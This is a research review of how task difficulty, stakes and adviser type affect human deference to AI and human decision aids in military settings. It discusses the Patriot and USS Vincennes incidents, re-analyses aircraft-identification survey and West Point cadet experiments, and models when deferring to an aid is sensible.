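# How task difficulty and stakes affect deference to AI and human decision aids in military and security tasks

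## What deference to a decision aid is and how it is measured

Military and security organisations make many decisions with the help of decision aids, which are sources of advice, human or automated, whose recommendations a decision-maker may accept or reject. An intelligence analyst who proposes a target is a decision aid, and so is software that ranks convoy routes or labels the aircraft on a radar screen. Armed forces now use automated aids in combat. During the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to help find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the system got information to senior commanders in minutes, when the same work had once taken hours or days.

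Deference to a decision aid, which many researchers call reliance, means adopting the aid's recommendation in place of one's own judgment. In a typical case, an operator studies a radar track and judges that the aircraft is hostile, the aid identifies it as friendly, and the operator has to act on one answer or the other. How often people defer might depend on how difficult the task is and how large the consequences of a mistake would be, two conditions that matter especially in military work. People may also treat a machine's advice differently from a human analyst's.

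Most experiments on AI advice use civilian tasks. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies in which people may follow or ignore a system's prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. It lists only one task in military planning, where participants directed unmanned vehicles, and one in cybersecurity monitoring.

### Deference, trust, orders and delegation

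Deference is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, the expectation that the aid will perform well. A watch officer may follow a system she doubts because she has no time to check it, or overrule one she trusts because she can see the aircraft's markings. Kahn and colleagues measured both trust and deference in an experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and civilians of similar age. The two groups' average trust scores were almost the same (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets changed their answers after advice little more than half as often as the civilians. This is only rough evidence of a gap between trust and deference, because the questionnaire asked about AI in general and the cadets were better at the task to begin with.

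A recommendation also differs from an order. A lieutenant who fires because a captain told him to is obeying, and he may still believe the target is the wrong one. An aid has no such authority, so an operator can reject its advice without disobeying anyone. This distinction is less clear when an organisation instructs its operators to follow the aid. Kahn and colleagues argue that if senior officers set standard procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are responsible for the resulting errors, which are not evidence of bias in the operator.

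Delegation differs from deference in that someone hands a class of decisions to a system in advance, and nobody then judges each case. A commander who sets a missile battery to fire by itself at anything that meets certain criteria is delegating. If the battery needs a human's consent before each launch, that person still has a decision to make and may defer to the system.

### Too much reliance and too little

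Automation bias is relying on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, such as when a radar operator lets a missile through because no alarm sounded. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong instruction, such as by firing at a friendly jet because the system labelled it hostile.

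Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that following it would be better. Someone who rejects advice from an untested program is therefore being careful rather than averse. Experimenters often have to use a cruder measure. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues counted any failure to follow correct AI advice as aversion, and they concede that this cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

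Automation bias is following the aid when its advice is wrong, and aversion is overruling it when its advice is right. Because the two errors occur in different cases, reducing one need not increase the other. An operator who can tell good advice from bad will show little of either. Kahn and colleagues accept that both can be low but hold that high automation bias requires low aversion. That seems too strong, because a person who judges advice poorly could follow the aid mostly when it is wrong and overrule it mostly when it is right, and would then score high on both.

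Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. A bad outcome therefore does not prove bad reliance. Suppose an operator working alone classifies 60 aircraft in 100 correctly, the aid classifies 90 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 42 aircraft, and the aid will be right about 36 of those. If the operator cannot check the advice, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, her best policy is to follow the aid every time, even though it will be wrong in the other six disagreements. It would be odd to call those six errors automation bias, since she relied on the aid no more than its record warranted.

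The interpretation changes if she could have caught the six by looking at the shape of the wings. The meaning of a wrong final answer therefore depends a good deal on the advice's verifiability, which is whether a person can check it against evidence in front of them.

### First answer, advice, final answer

In the standard experiment, a participant gives a first answer, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. In the West Point study, participants classified pictures of aircraft as belonging to their own side or the enemy's. They then read a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either confirmed or revised their answer. The experimenters had scripted the advice and decided at random whether it would be correct, so no working AI took part. Scripting lets experimenters present identical advice under either label, so any difference in how people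 respond must come from the label.

Recording the first answer shows researchers what the person thought before the advice arrived, which real operations rarely record. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than they would a passing impression. The method also differs from work at a real console, where the system's label is often on the screen from the start and the operator may never form a separate view. People also sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice, and an experiment can subtract these changes only if it gives an unadvised group the same chance to revise. The West Point study did not do this, and for a related reason Kahn and colleagues note that their design captures only errors of commission.

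For choices between categories, the usual measure is the switching rate, the share of decisions in which a person changes the first answer after receiving advice. Numerical estimates allow something finer, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an officer estimates that a convoy has 40 vehicles, the aid estimates 60, and the officer settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5, because the officer moved halfway to the aid's estimate. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it outright gives 1. The ratio is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and when the two are close, small changes in the final answer produce large changes in the weight. With a first estimate of 40, advice of 41 and a final answer of 43, the weight is 3, but this doesn't mean that the officer deferred three times as much as someone who adopted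 the advice. Averages can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.5 might describe a group in which everyone compromised or one in which half the people ignored the aid and the other half copied it.

If the aid's estimates are much better than the officer's, a weight near 1 may be right, so a high weight does not mean that the officer defers too much.

### Why a count of changed answers is not enough

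Deference is observable only when the person and the aid disagree, because a person who keeps an answer the aid agrees with is neither following nor rejecting its advice. Suppose two operators each classify 100 aircraft with an aid, and each changes ten answers to match its advice. Both have a switching rate of 10 per cent, but if one disagreed with the aid 20 times and the other 50 times, the first gave way in half of the disagreements and the second in a fifth. Deference must therefore be measured as a share of disagreements, since a share of all cases would make a person who often agrees with the aid look stubborn.

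Some published rates seem to include trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of 516 trials. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and about four in nine of those rounds came with AI advice, which would give about 524 trials with AI advice in total. The 516 trials can therefore hardly all be disagreements. They probably include trials in which cadets were right from the start, received correct advice and had nothing to change.

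A switching rate, even with the right denominator, does not show whether the advice was right. The West Point study therefore uses four terms that account for both the advice and the person's response. Following right advice is correct use, and rejecting it is algorithm aversion. Rejecting wrong advice is a correct reject, and following it is automation bias. The reservations above about the labels "algorithm aversion" and "automation bias" still apply. The table gives invented counts for four operators. Each disagreed with the aid 40 times about whether an aircraft was friend or foe, and the aid was right in 20 of those disagreements.

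| Operator | Followed right advice | Rejected right advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected wrong advice | Switching rate | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 18 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 50% | 36 of 40 |
| Boyd | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 20 of 40 |
| Cole | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 50% | 10 of 40 |
| Dunn | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 75% | 30 of 40 |

Ames, Boyd and Cole all switch half the time, but Ames is close to ideal, Boyd does no better than chance, and Cole has a high rate of both errors (75 per cent each). Dunn switches more than any of them and still does better than Boyd and Cole. So an experimental condition that raises the switching rate increases deference, but whether that is too much deference depends on how the extra switches divide between right and wrong advice, and on whether people had any way to tell the two apart.

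### Two air-defence cases

Discussions of military automation often cite two disasters. US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues contrast the two in their 2024 brief, presenting the Army as relying more on its machine and the Navy as relying more on its people. Both cases are useful tests of the definitions, but neither fits them as neatly as this contrast suggests.

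Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft and guides interceptors towards them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that the troops should have had a larger part in choosing targets, as SpaceNews reported from the summary.

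Whether Patriot crews delegated or deferred depends on the mode they were using. In automatic engagement mode, which Army guidance from 2002 made the default, Patriot fires at threats that meet set parameters unless a human stops it, so crews delegate the decision to the system. In semi-automatic mode, a human has to order the engagement. Kahn and colleagues report that some of the incidents happened in semi-automatic mode, when an operator confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. Those operators deferred to the system and made errors of commission.

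It is less clear whether the Patriot crews showed automation bias. Critics described their training as rote drill that required little judgment, and doctrine favoured speed, so some of the apparent bias was close to doing what they had learned. The Board also blamed poorly performing identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. An operator with little other information might reasonably have followed the system. The case against the organisation is stronger than the case against the operators, because the weakness was an old one. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as writing that the problem was "not exactly a surprise".

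The Vincennes carried Aegis, a naval system that combines long-range radar with computers and weapons control. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian small boats, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with some 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. In the 2024 brief, Aegis also identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew failed to recognise the information rather than rejecting it.

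The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) does not support this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which remained a matter for human judgment. The earliest label in the timeline, "unknown-assumed enemy", came from an operator. The released text, which has deletions, records no system output identifying the aircraft as civilian.

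Aegis did hold accurate data. Its tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off and sending a single transponder code, 6760 in Mode III. Airliners use that mode, but military aircraft can too, so the code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one.

The crew created the false picture. An identification supervisor briefly saw a code in Mode II, a military mode, on a separate indicator and reported a possible F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the supervisor had left the indicator's range setting on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor checked the flight schedule and found no match, partly because the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The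 Fog of War*. Another crew member then began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The ship's senior air-warfare officer passed this on to Captain Rogers without looking at the readout in front of him, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them."

So the Vincennes is mainly a case of deference to human advisers. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, and in that sense the crew used the machine too little. But they neglected data rather than rejecting a recommendation, because Aegis had made none. The captain did receive correct advice from a person. One officer, watching the altitude rise, stood up and called out that this might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain also didn't simply do as his advisers told him. When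 the air-warfare officer asked to engage at 20 miles, the captain held off because the aircraft was giving off no radar emissions.

The senior officers who reviewed the Department of Defense investigation disagreed about how much the deference mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, and he censured the air-warfare officer for failing to verify it. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, since an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship would have looked just as threatening without it. He added that nobody can double-check every report in battle, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. The disagreement concerns appropriate reliance, and whether reliance was appropriate may differ between the air-warfare officer and the captain. The air-warfare officer could have checked the altitude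 with a glance. The captain had less than four minutes from first hearing of the threat, was also fighting a surface battle, and had large screens that could not show altitude.

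## The aircraft identification experiments

The aircraft task comes from two linked studies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave it to about 9,000 members of the public in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to the West Point cadets. Only the public survey compares easier with harder cases, so it provides most of the evidence on difficulty.

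### The 2022 survey

Two polling firms recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this job in practice, and that nothing suggests those personnel would do it differently. The cadet results below count against that assumption.

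Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with clear pictures and no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right. In the first five of the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 seconds to look at an aircraft with partly hidden features. In the last five, they had 7 seconds, and one feature was completely hidden.

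After giving a first answer, participants usually read a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message also described the aid's readiness, meaning what participants were told about its testing and training. An aid with high readiness had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", while one with low readiness was still going through both. Apart from the type of aid, the AI and human messages were identical. Horowitz and Kahn randomised the type of aid, its readiness and whether the advice was right, which gives eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, the control, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

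The advice was therefore right about half the time, although participants couldn't have known this in advance. When there are only two possible answers, random advice contradicts a participant's first answer in half of all rounds, however accurate the participant is. A difference in switching between the easier and the harder rounds therefore can't come from more frequent disagreement with the aid in one of them.

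Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Assuming they almost never changed an answer that matched the advice, they changed their answers in about 46 per cent of the rounds where they and the aid disagreed.

### More switching in the harder rounds

Horowitz and Kahn ran one regression on the rounds with AI advice and another on the rounds with human advice. Each regression estimates how the chance of switching changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. The table gives the main results in percentage points, with standard errors (a measure of each estimate's uncertainty) in brackets.

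| Change in the switching rate | With AI advice | With human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harder round instead of easier | +3.5 (0.4) | +4.1 (0.4) |
| High described readiness instead of low | +1.7 (0.4) | +1.6 (0.4) |
| Each practice aircraft identified correctly | −1.1 (0.2) | −0.8 (0.2) |

People deferred more in the harder rounds, whether their adviser was an AI or a human. Both effects are modest, but they are at least eight times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. With AI advice, the switching rate rose from roughly 21 to 25 per cent overall, and from about 43 to 50 per cent when the person and the AI disagreed.

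The effect looks slightly larger with human advice (a coefficient of 0.041 against 0.035), but Horowitz and Kahn do not test the difference. A rough test using the published figures gives a gap of 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.57 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.5 to +1.7 points. A gap at least this large would turn up about three times in ten even if the true effects were identical. This test treats the two estimates as independent. They are not quite independent, because the same people received both kinds of advice, but the dependence would have to be very strong to change the conclusion. The data therefore give no good reason to think that difficulty raises deference to one adviser more than to the other, although a small difference remains possible.

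Horowitz and Kahn included difficulty as a background factor and had no hypothesis about it, because they thought earlier research had already established its effect. Their survey concentrated on people's knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. Perhaps for that reason, the design isolates difficulty poorly from other factors.

### What changed along with difficulty

Task difficulty means how likely a person is to misjudge a case when working alone. In this experiment, viewing time and the visibility of the features changed together, so it is impossible to tell which one caused the extra switching. A participant may follow advice because she had too little time to form her own view or, even with plenty of time, because the wing tips were hidden.

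Difficulty also affected whether participants could check the advice. Kahn and colleagues explain that participants could see enough in the easier rounds to confirm the right answer, but that the hidden feature in the harder rounds made this impossible. A person who can't check the advice may have good reason to follow it, so some of the extra deference could be sensible. Even in the easier rounds, participants may have had to check from memory. The example advice screen in the cadet study's appendix seems to contain the recommendation, the first answer and the two options, but no picture.

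The harder rounds also always came last. By the sixth round a participant had usually seen four or five recommendations, about half of them wrong, and might have caught some of the errors. That would tend to lower trust in later advice, and the true effect of difficulty would then be larger than the measured one. But participants who were getting tired might have switched more readily in the later rounds regardless of difficulty. Randomizing the order of the rounds would have removed this problem.

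It is also unclear how much harder the harder rounds were, because the article's main results do not give the accuracy of first answers at each level. In practice, with clear pictures and unlimited time, participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft correctly, or 53 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If they did no better in the easier test rounds, they were already wrong at least 47 per cent of the time, and hiding another feature could raise the average error rate by only about three points before it reached the level of guessing. Feedback during practice may have improved their accuracy, which would leave room for a larger increase in errors. Some of the effect may come from how hard the rounds felt.

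Some of the extra switches may also have been second thoughts. The control condition cannot show whether they were, because participants in it had no chance to revise their answers. Horowitz and Kahn do not report how often people in the easier and harder rounds abandoned an answer that the aid had just endorsed. Such switches are not deference to the aid, so counting them would help show how often people had second thoughts.

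The experiments did not vary the stakes. Participants made the same choice between friend and enemy in every round, and no condition changed the consequences of a mistake. In the abstract of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) mention that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise, but they are summarising earlier research on algorithm aversion, not reporting a result of the survey.

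### AI or human adviser, and how well trained

In a third regression, which combined all the rounds, Horowitz and Kahn report a coefficient of 0.045 for AI advice, which corresponds to people being 4.5 percentage points more likely to switch when the adviser was an AI. This difference is probably an artefact of the control rounds.

The combined regression uses 90,160 rounds, but only 80,158 have data on switching. The missing 10,002 are about one round in nine, which is the share of control rounds. The regression therefore seems to treat the control rounds, in which people could not switch, as ones in which they chose not to, and to put them in the comparison group with human advice. If people switched 23 per cent of the time with either adviser, the average rate in this group of 40,255 human-advice rounds and 10,002 control rounds would be only 18.4 per cent. AI advice would then appear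 to have a 4.6-point advantage over the comparison group, despite having the same effect as human advice.

The coefficient for difficulty supports the same conclusion. It is 0.034 in the combined regression, lower than in either separate regression (0.035 and 0.041). An estimate that combines two groups should normally fall between their separate estimates. But if a ninth of the rounds could not show any switching, an average effect of 0.038 would shrink to 0.034. Horowitz and Kahn do not discuss this, and the explanation is an inference from their published numbers. If it is right, people deferred to AI and human advisers about equally.

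Horowitz and Kahn also report an interaction between the type of adviser and how well trained it was said to be. People switched most often for the human analyst when the aid was fully trained, but more often for the AI when training was still under way. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people might prefer a half-trained algorithm to a half-trained person, whom they expect to make mistakes. This pattern would require training to matter more for human advisers than for AI ones, but the regressions give nearly identical effects, 1.6 points for humans and 1.7 for AI. Any crossover must have been very small, and it is weak evidence for a theory about how people judge machines and analysts.

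The effect of readiness is better supported. People switched more often when the message described the aid as extensively tested and trained, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Readiness mattered less than the difficulty of the round, although this description was the only information participants had about the aid's quality.

For AI advice, the effect depended on people's trust in AI. Those with below-median trust paid little attention to the description, while those above the median switched substantially more for a well-trained system. Horowitz and Kahn conclude more broadly that people with positive attitudes towards AI rely on it more, but their regressions do not clearly support this. The attitude score has a negative coefficient in all four models that include it, which would mean that people who liked AI more switched less. Perhaps a high score stands for a negative attitude,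 but Horowitz and Kahn do not say so.

### Practice scores

Participants who did well in practice changed their answers less often afterwards. With AI advice, those who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched just over 25 per cent of the time, and those with a perfect score switched 18 per cent of the time. The exception was advice from the fully trained human analyst, after which participants switched about 24 per cent of the time whatever their practice score.

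Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence because the feedback showed people how well they were doing. They did not ask participants how confident they felt. The score is also a poor measure of skill. Guessing on all five aircraft would have produced scores with a standard deviation of 1.12, and the actual figure was 1.21, so most of the difference between high and low scorers was luck. A lucky score can still make someone confident, and the self-confidence explanation may well be correct, but the result is weaker evidence that people who are better at a task defer less.

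### Background in AI

The "curve" in the article's title describes how deference changes with people's background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured that background with an index from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions about AI made up a fifth of the index, and the rest was split equally between familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI) and experience (programming and using AI applications). Horowitz and Kahn expected complete beginners to be wary of AI, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to be somewhere in between. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

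Switching after AI advice rose and then fell. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with no background, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the top of the index. The rise was steepest for familiarity alone, where the rate went from 19 to 29 per cent before falling to 22.

The data support the rise better than the fall. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, and the highest score in the summary table is 0.86. The coefficients in the article imply a curve that peaks at about 0.42, so predicted switching was still rising across the range that held most of the sample. On that curve, switching falls to 16 per cent only at a score of 1, which nobody had. At 0.86 it would be about 19 per cent, hardly different from the rate for people with no background. A plot of the raw averages peaks much earlier, close to the mean score of 0.22, so the turning point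 depends heavily on the method. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on the quiz, so there is little evidence of how experts behave.

Horowitz and Kahn call the high part of the curve automation bias and the low part aversion. But the curve counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so a higher point doesn't necessarily mean more bias.

In the appendix, Horowitz and Kahn examine answer changes by people with low practice scores, counting only those that corrected a mistake or introduced one. The share that were corrections rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. This is some evidence that people who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad, but AI knowledge was not randomly assigned, so those people may have differed in other ways.

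### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets from West Point's compulsory course on international relations. They emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit, which did not depend on accuracy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

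Their main finding is that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both figures cover only the easier rounds, because participants could check the advice there. They are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. On both measures, cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

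The figures for algorithm aversion are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report almost the same rate for the public (45.1 per cent) as for the cadets (44.4 per cent), and they conclude that the cadets' advantage does not extend to this error. But the public's total, like the cadets' total discussed in the previous section, seems to include trials in which people already agreed with correct advice. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, the expected number of trials with AI advice is about 1,560, and Kahn and colleagues report 1,592. They describe selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but random advice should have done so in only about half of the trials with AI advice.

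The table shows how much this could matter. The rows marked "estimate" are not from the paper. They assume that the advice was right in exactly half of the trials and that first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, when cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
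| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Published count of "algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| Correct advice (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
| Correct advice after a wrong first answer (estimate) | 59 | 382 |
| Followed correct advice (estimate) | 29 | 78 |
| Rejected correct advice after a wrong first answer (estimate) | 30 | 304 |

On these assumptions, cadets rejected a needed correction about 30 times, not 229. That is roughly half of their opportunities, compared with about four-fifths for the public. The cadets would have done better than the public on both kinds of error. The cadet data would also give little support to the claim that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, since the counts would be about 30 and 20.

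These estimates are fragile. If the cadets were right 85 per cent of the time in the easier rounds, only about ten real rejections would remain. The public's figures also look strange, because they imply that people switched to a wrong answer almost twice as often as to a right one, in rounds where they could check. People may have improved since practice, so that more of them started with a right answer. Kahn and colleagues could settle this by counting only the real disagreements in their data.

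The overall switching rates are also inconsistent. They are 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets in the paper's descriptive tables, but 11.6 and 6.5 per cent in its discussion of switching. Control rounds can't explain the gap, because including them would only lower the 23 per cent to about 20. The lower figures are roughly half the higher ones, so they may count only switches in one direction, such as those towards wrong advice, but Kahn and colleagues do not say. On either set of figures, cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

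Kahn and colleagues use the lower set to compare the advisers. Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the aid was described as fully trained and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The rates for AI and human advisers were almost the same (6.5 and 6.1 per cent). In the matched public sample, neither the type of adviser nor its training had a statistically significant effect. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' greater deference to the trained aid as a sign of good calibration. This deference was reasonable given what the cadets had read, but it could not have made them more accurate, because the aid described as trained was wrong as often as the untrained one. Kahn and colleagues do not compare the cadets' easier and harder rounds, so it is unknown whether difficulty affected cadets as it affected the public.

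### Why the cadets were different

Being a cadet was the only factor in the adjusted analysis that clearly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. AI background did not, which counts against the idea that cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the curve from the 2022 survey, past the point where people rely too much. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, against 0.25 for the matched public. A score of 0.41 is past the peak on the curve of raw averages, but almost exactly at the peak of the regression curve, where the most switching is expected. The 2026 index weights its parts differently and adds degree subject, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the curve does little to explain the cadets' restraint.

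The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took part three years later, after the release of ChatGPT, and the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and people who can do a task themselves need advice less. The adjusted analysis controls for sex and practice score but not for year or country. The cadets had volunteered, so they may have been more interested in the subject than cadets who did not take part.

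The study can't show that training caused the difference because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point, a limitation Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence allows. The article also describes the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, but participants never used one. It quotes Horowitz describing the cadets' training as "probably not representative of the average military right now".

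## Why harder tasks raise deference

People in the aircraft survey deferred slightly more in the harder rounds, but the design could not separate the effect of having too little time from that of having too little visible evidence. "Difficulty" covers several conditions that can occur separately, and only some of them make deference sensible rather than just convenient.

### Four things called difficulty

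A task is difficult in the strict sense when an operator working alone has a high chance of error. This kind of difficulty could raise deference by making her less confident in her own judgment, but only if she notices how often she is wrong.

A task can be hard even when the aid's advice is easy to check. An analyst may need hours to find a camouflaged missile launcher in a satellite photograph, but once an aid marks the spot, she can see in seconds whether a launcher is there. A forecast that a particular unit will attack next week is much harder to check, however well she knows the unit. When checking is slow or impossible, she has to decide whether to accept the advice based mostly on what she believes about the aid.

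Other tasks are difficult because they involve many steps or cues. A planner comparing six convoy routes by bridge limits, fuel, weather and reports of ambushes may find each comparison simple and usually reach the right answer. But the comparisons take a long time, and so does checking someone else's answer. She may accept a recommended route to save effort, even if she is confident she could find it herself.

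Workload and time pressure come from the operator's situation. An aircraft with clear markings is hard to identify when the operator is also answering two radios and has ten seconds to decide. She may know how to check the aid's label but have no attention to spare for it.

Researchers often treat workload, task complexity and time constraint together. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare, lists all three as conditions that strain people's cognitive resources. Lai and colleagues' survey of experiments on AI advice compares tasks by risk, required expertise, subjectivity and whether the AI imitates human judgment or discovers something new. The survey does not compare tasks by difficulty, which makes it hard to compare results across the experiments it covers.

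### When giving way is the better choice

A sensible operator would defer somewhat more to an aid on hard tasks. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. The operator is right with probability p when working alone, the aid is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. She can't check the aid's advice, and mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one is as serious as the reverse.

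The two disagree when exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the aid is right is q(1 − p), and the probability that only the operator is right is p(1 − q). When they disagree, therefore:

probability that the aid is right = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8) and the operator is right 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31, so she should keep her answer. If hidden features reduce her accuracy to 60 per cent but don't affect the aid's, the formula gives 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, so she should switch to the aid's answer.

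An operator who knew exactly how accurate she and the aid were would go with the more accurate of the two whenever they disagreed. Real operators don't know this exactly, and they differ in skill, so deference across a group should rise gradually as the task gets harder.

Disagreements also become more common in this example, rising from 26 to 44 per cent of cases. An operator who gives way in half of her disagreements on both tasks would change 13 per cent of her answers on the easier task and 22 per cent on the harder one. Her switching rate would rise by nine percentage points even though she was no more willing to defer. Random advice rules out this explanation in the aircraft survey, but it also means that q was 0.5, so the extra switching could not have helped anyone who was doing better than guessing.

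The assumption that the aid performs equally well on harder tasks is often doubtful. Fog, for example, obscures an aircraft from a camera as well as from a person. Suppose that in clear weather the operator is right 90 per cent of the time and the aid 95 per cent, and that in fog these figures fall to 60 and 55 per cent. When the two disagree, the aid is right 68 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 45 per cent in fog. The operator should defer less on the harder task, even though she is much less sure of her own answer.

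The operator's and the aid's errors may also coincide, for instance when both rely on the same misleading radar return. When the two disagree, she should still follow whichever is more accurate, because the share of cases that only the aid gets right, minus the share that only she gets right, is always q − p, however much their errors overlap. If p = 0.6, q = 0.8 and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 8 per cent of cases. If both are wrong in 15 per cent instead, they disagree in 30 per cent of cases rather than 44, and the aid is right in 83 per cent of those disagreements rather than 73. But when they agree, their shared answer is correct only 79 per cent of the time rather than 86, so an operator who treats the aid's agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident.

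Unequal prior odds matter more. Suppose 90 per cent of aircraft are friendly, the operator is right 90 per cent of the time and the aid 80 per cent, and each is as accurate on friendly aircraft as on hostile ones. If the operator's reading of the picture points to a hostile aircraft and the aid labels it friendly, the aid is right 80 per cent of the time because most aircraft are friendly, even though the operator is more accurate.

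### Self-confidence and the use of advice

People's behavior reflects a comparison like the one between p and q. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009), a dissertation on military target detection, describes experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant and chose between manual and automatic control of its pumps and heaters. The best predictor of their choice was the difference between their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Trust alone did not predict it. Choosing a control mode is closer to delegation than to deference, but the finding suggests why a hard task could raise deference while trust in the aid stays the same.

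People also seem to weigh their own experience against the adviser's. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgment task and then offered them advice. People took more advice from advisers who were more experienced than they were, and the amount grew with the gap. Even experienced people took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attribute to a reluctance to reject help completely. This can be sensible for numerical judgments, because moving a little towards a weaker adviser's estimate can cancel part of one's own error.

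In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had people steer a simulated farm vehicle, aided by an imperfect collision alarm. Those who had driven such vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms than those who had not. Experience was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could explain this result, but it fits the idea that people defer less on tasks they can do themselves.

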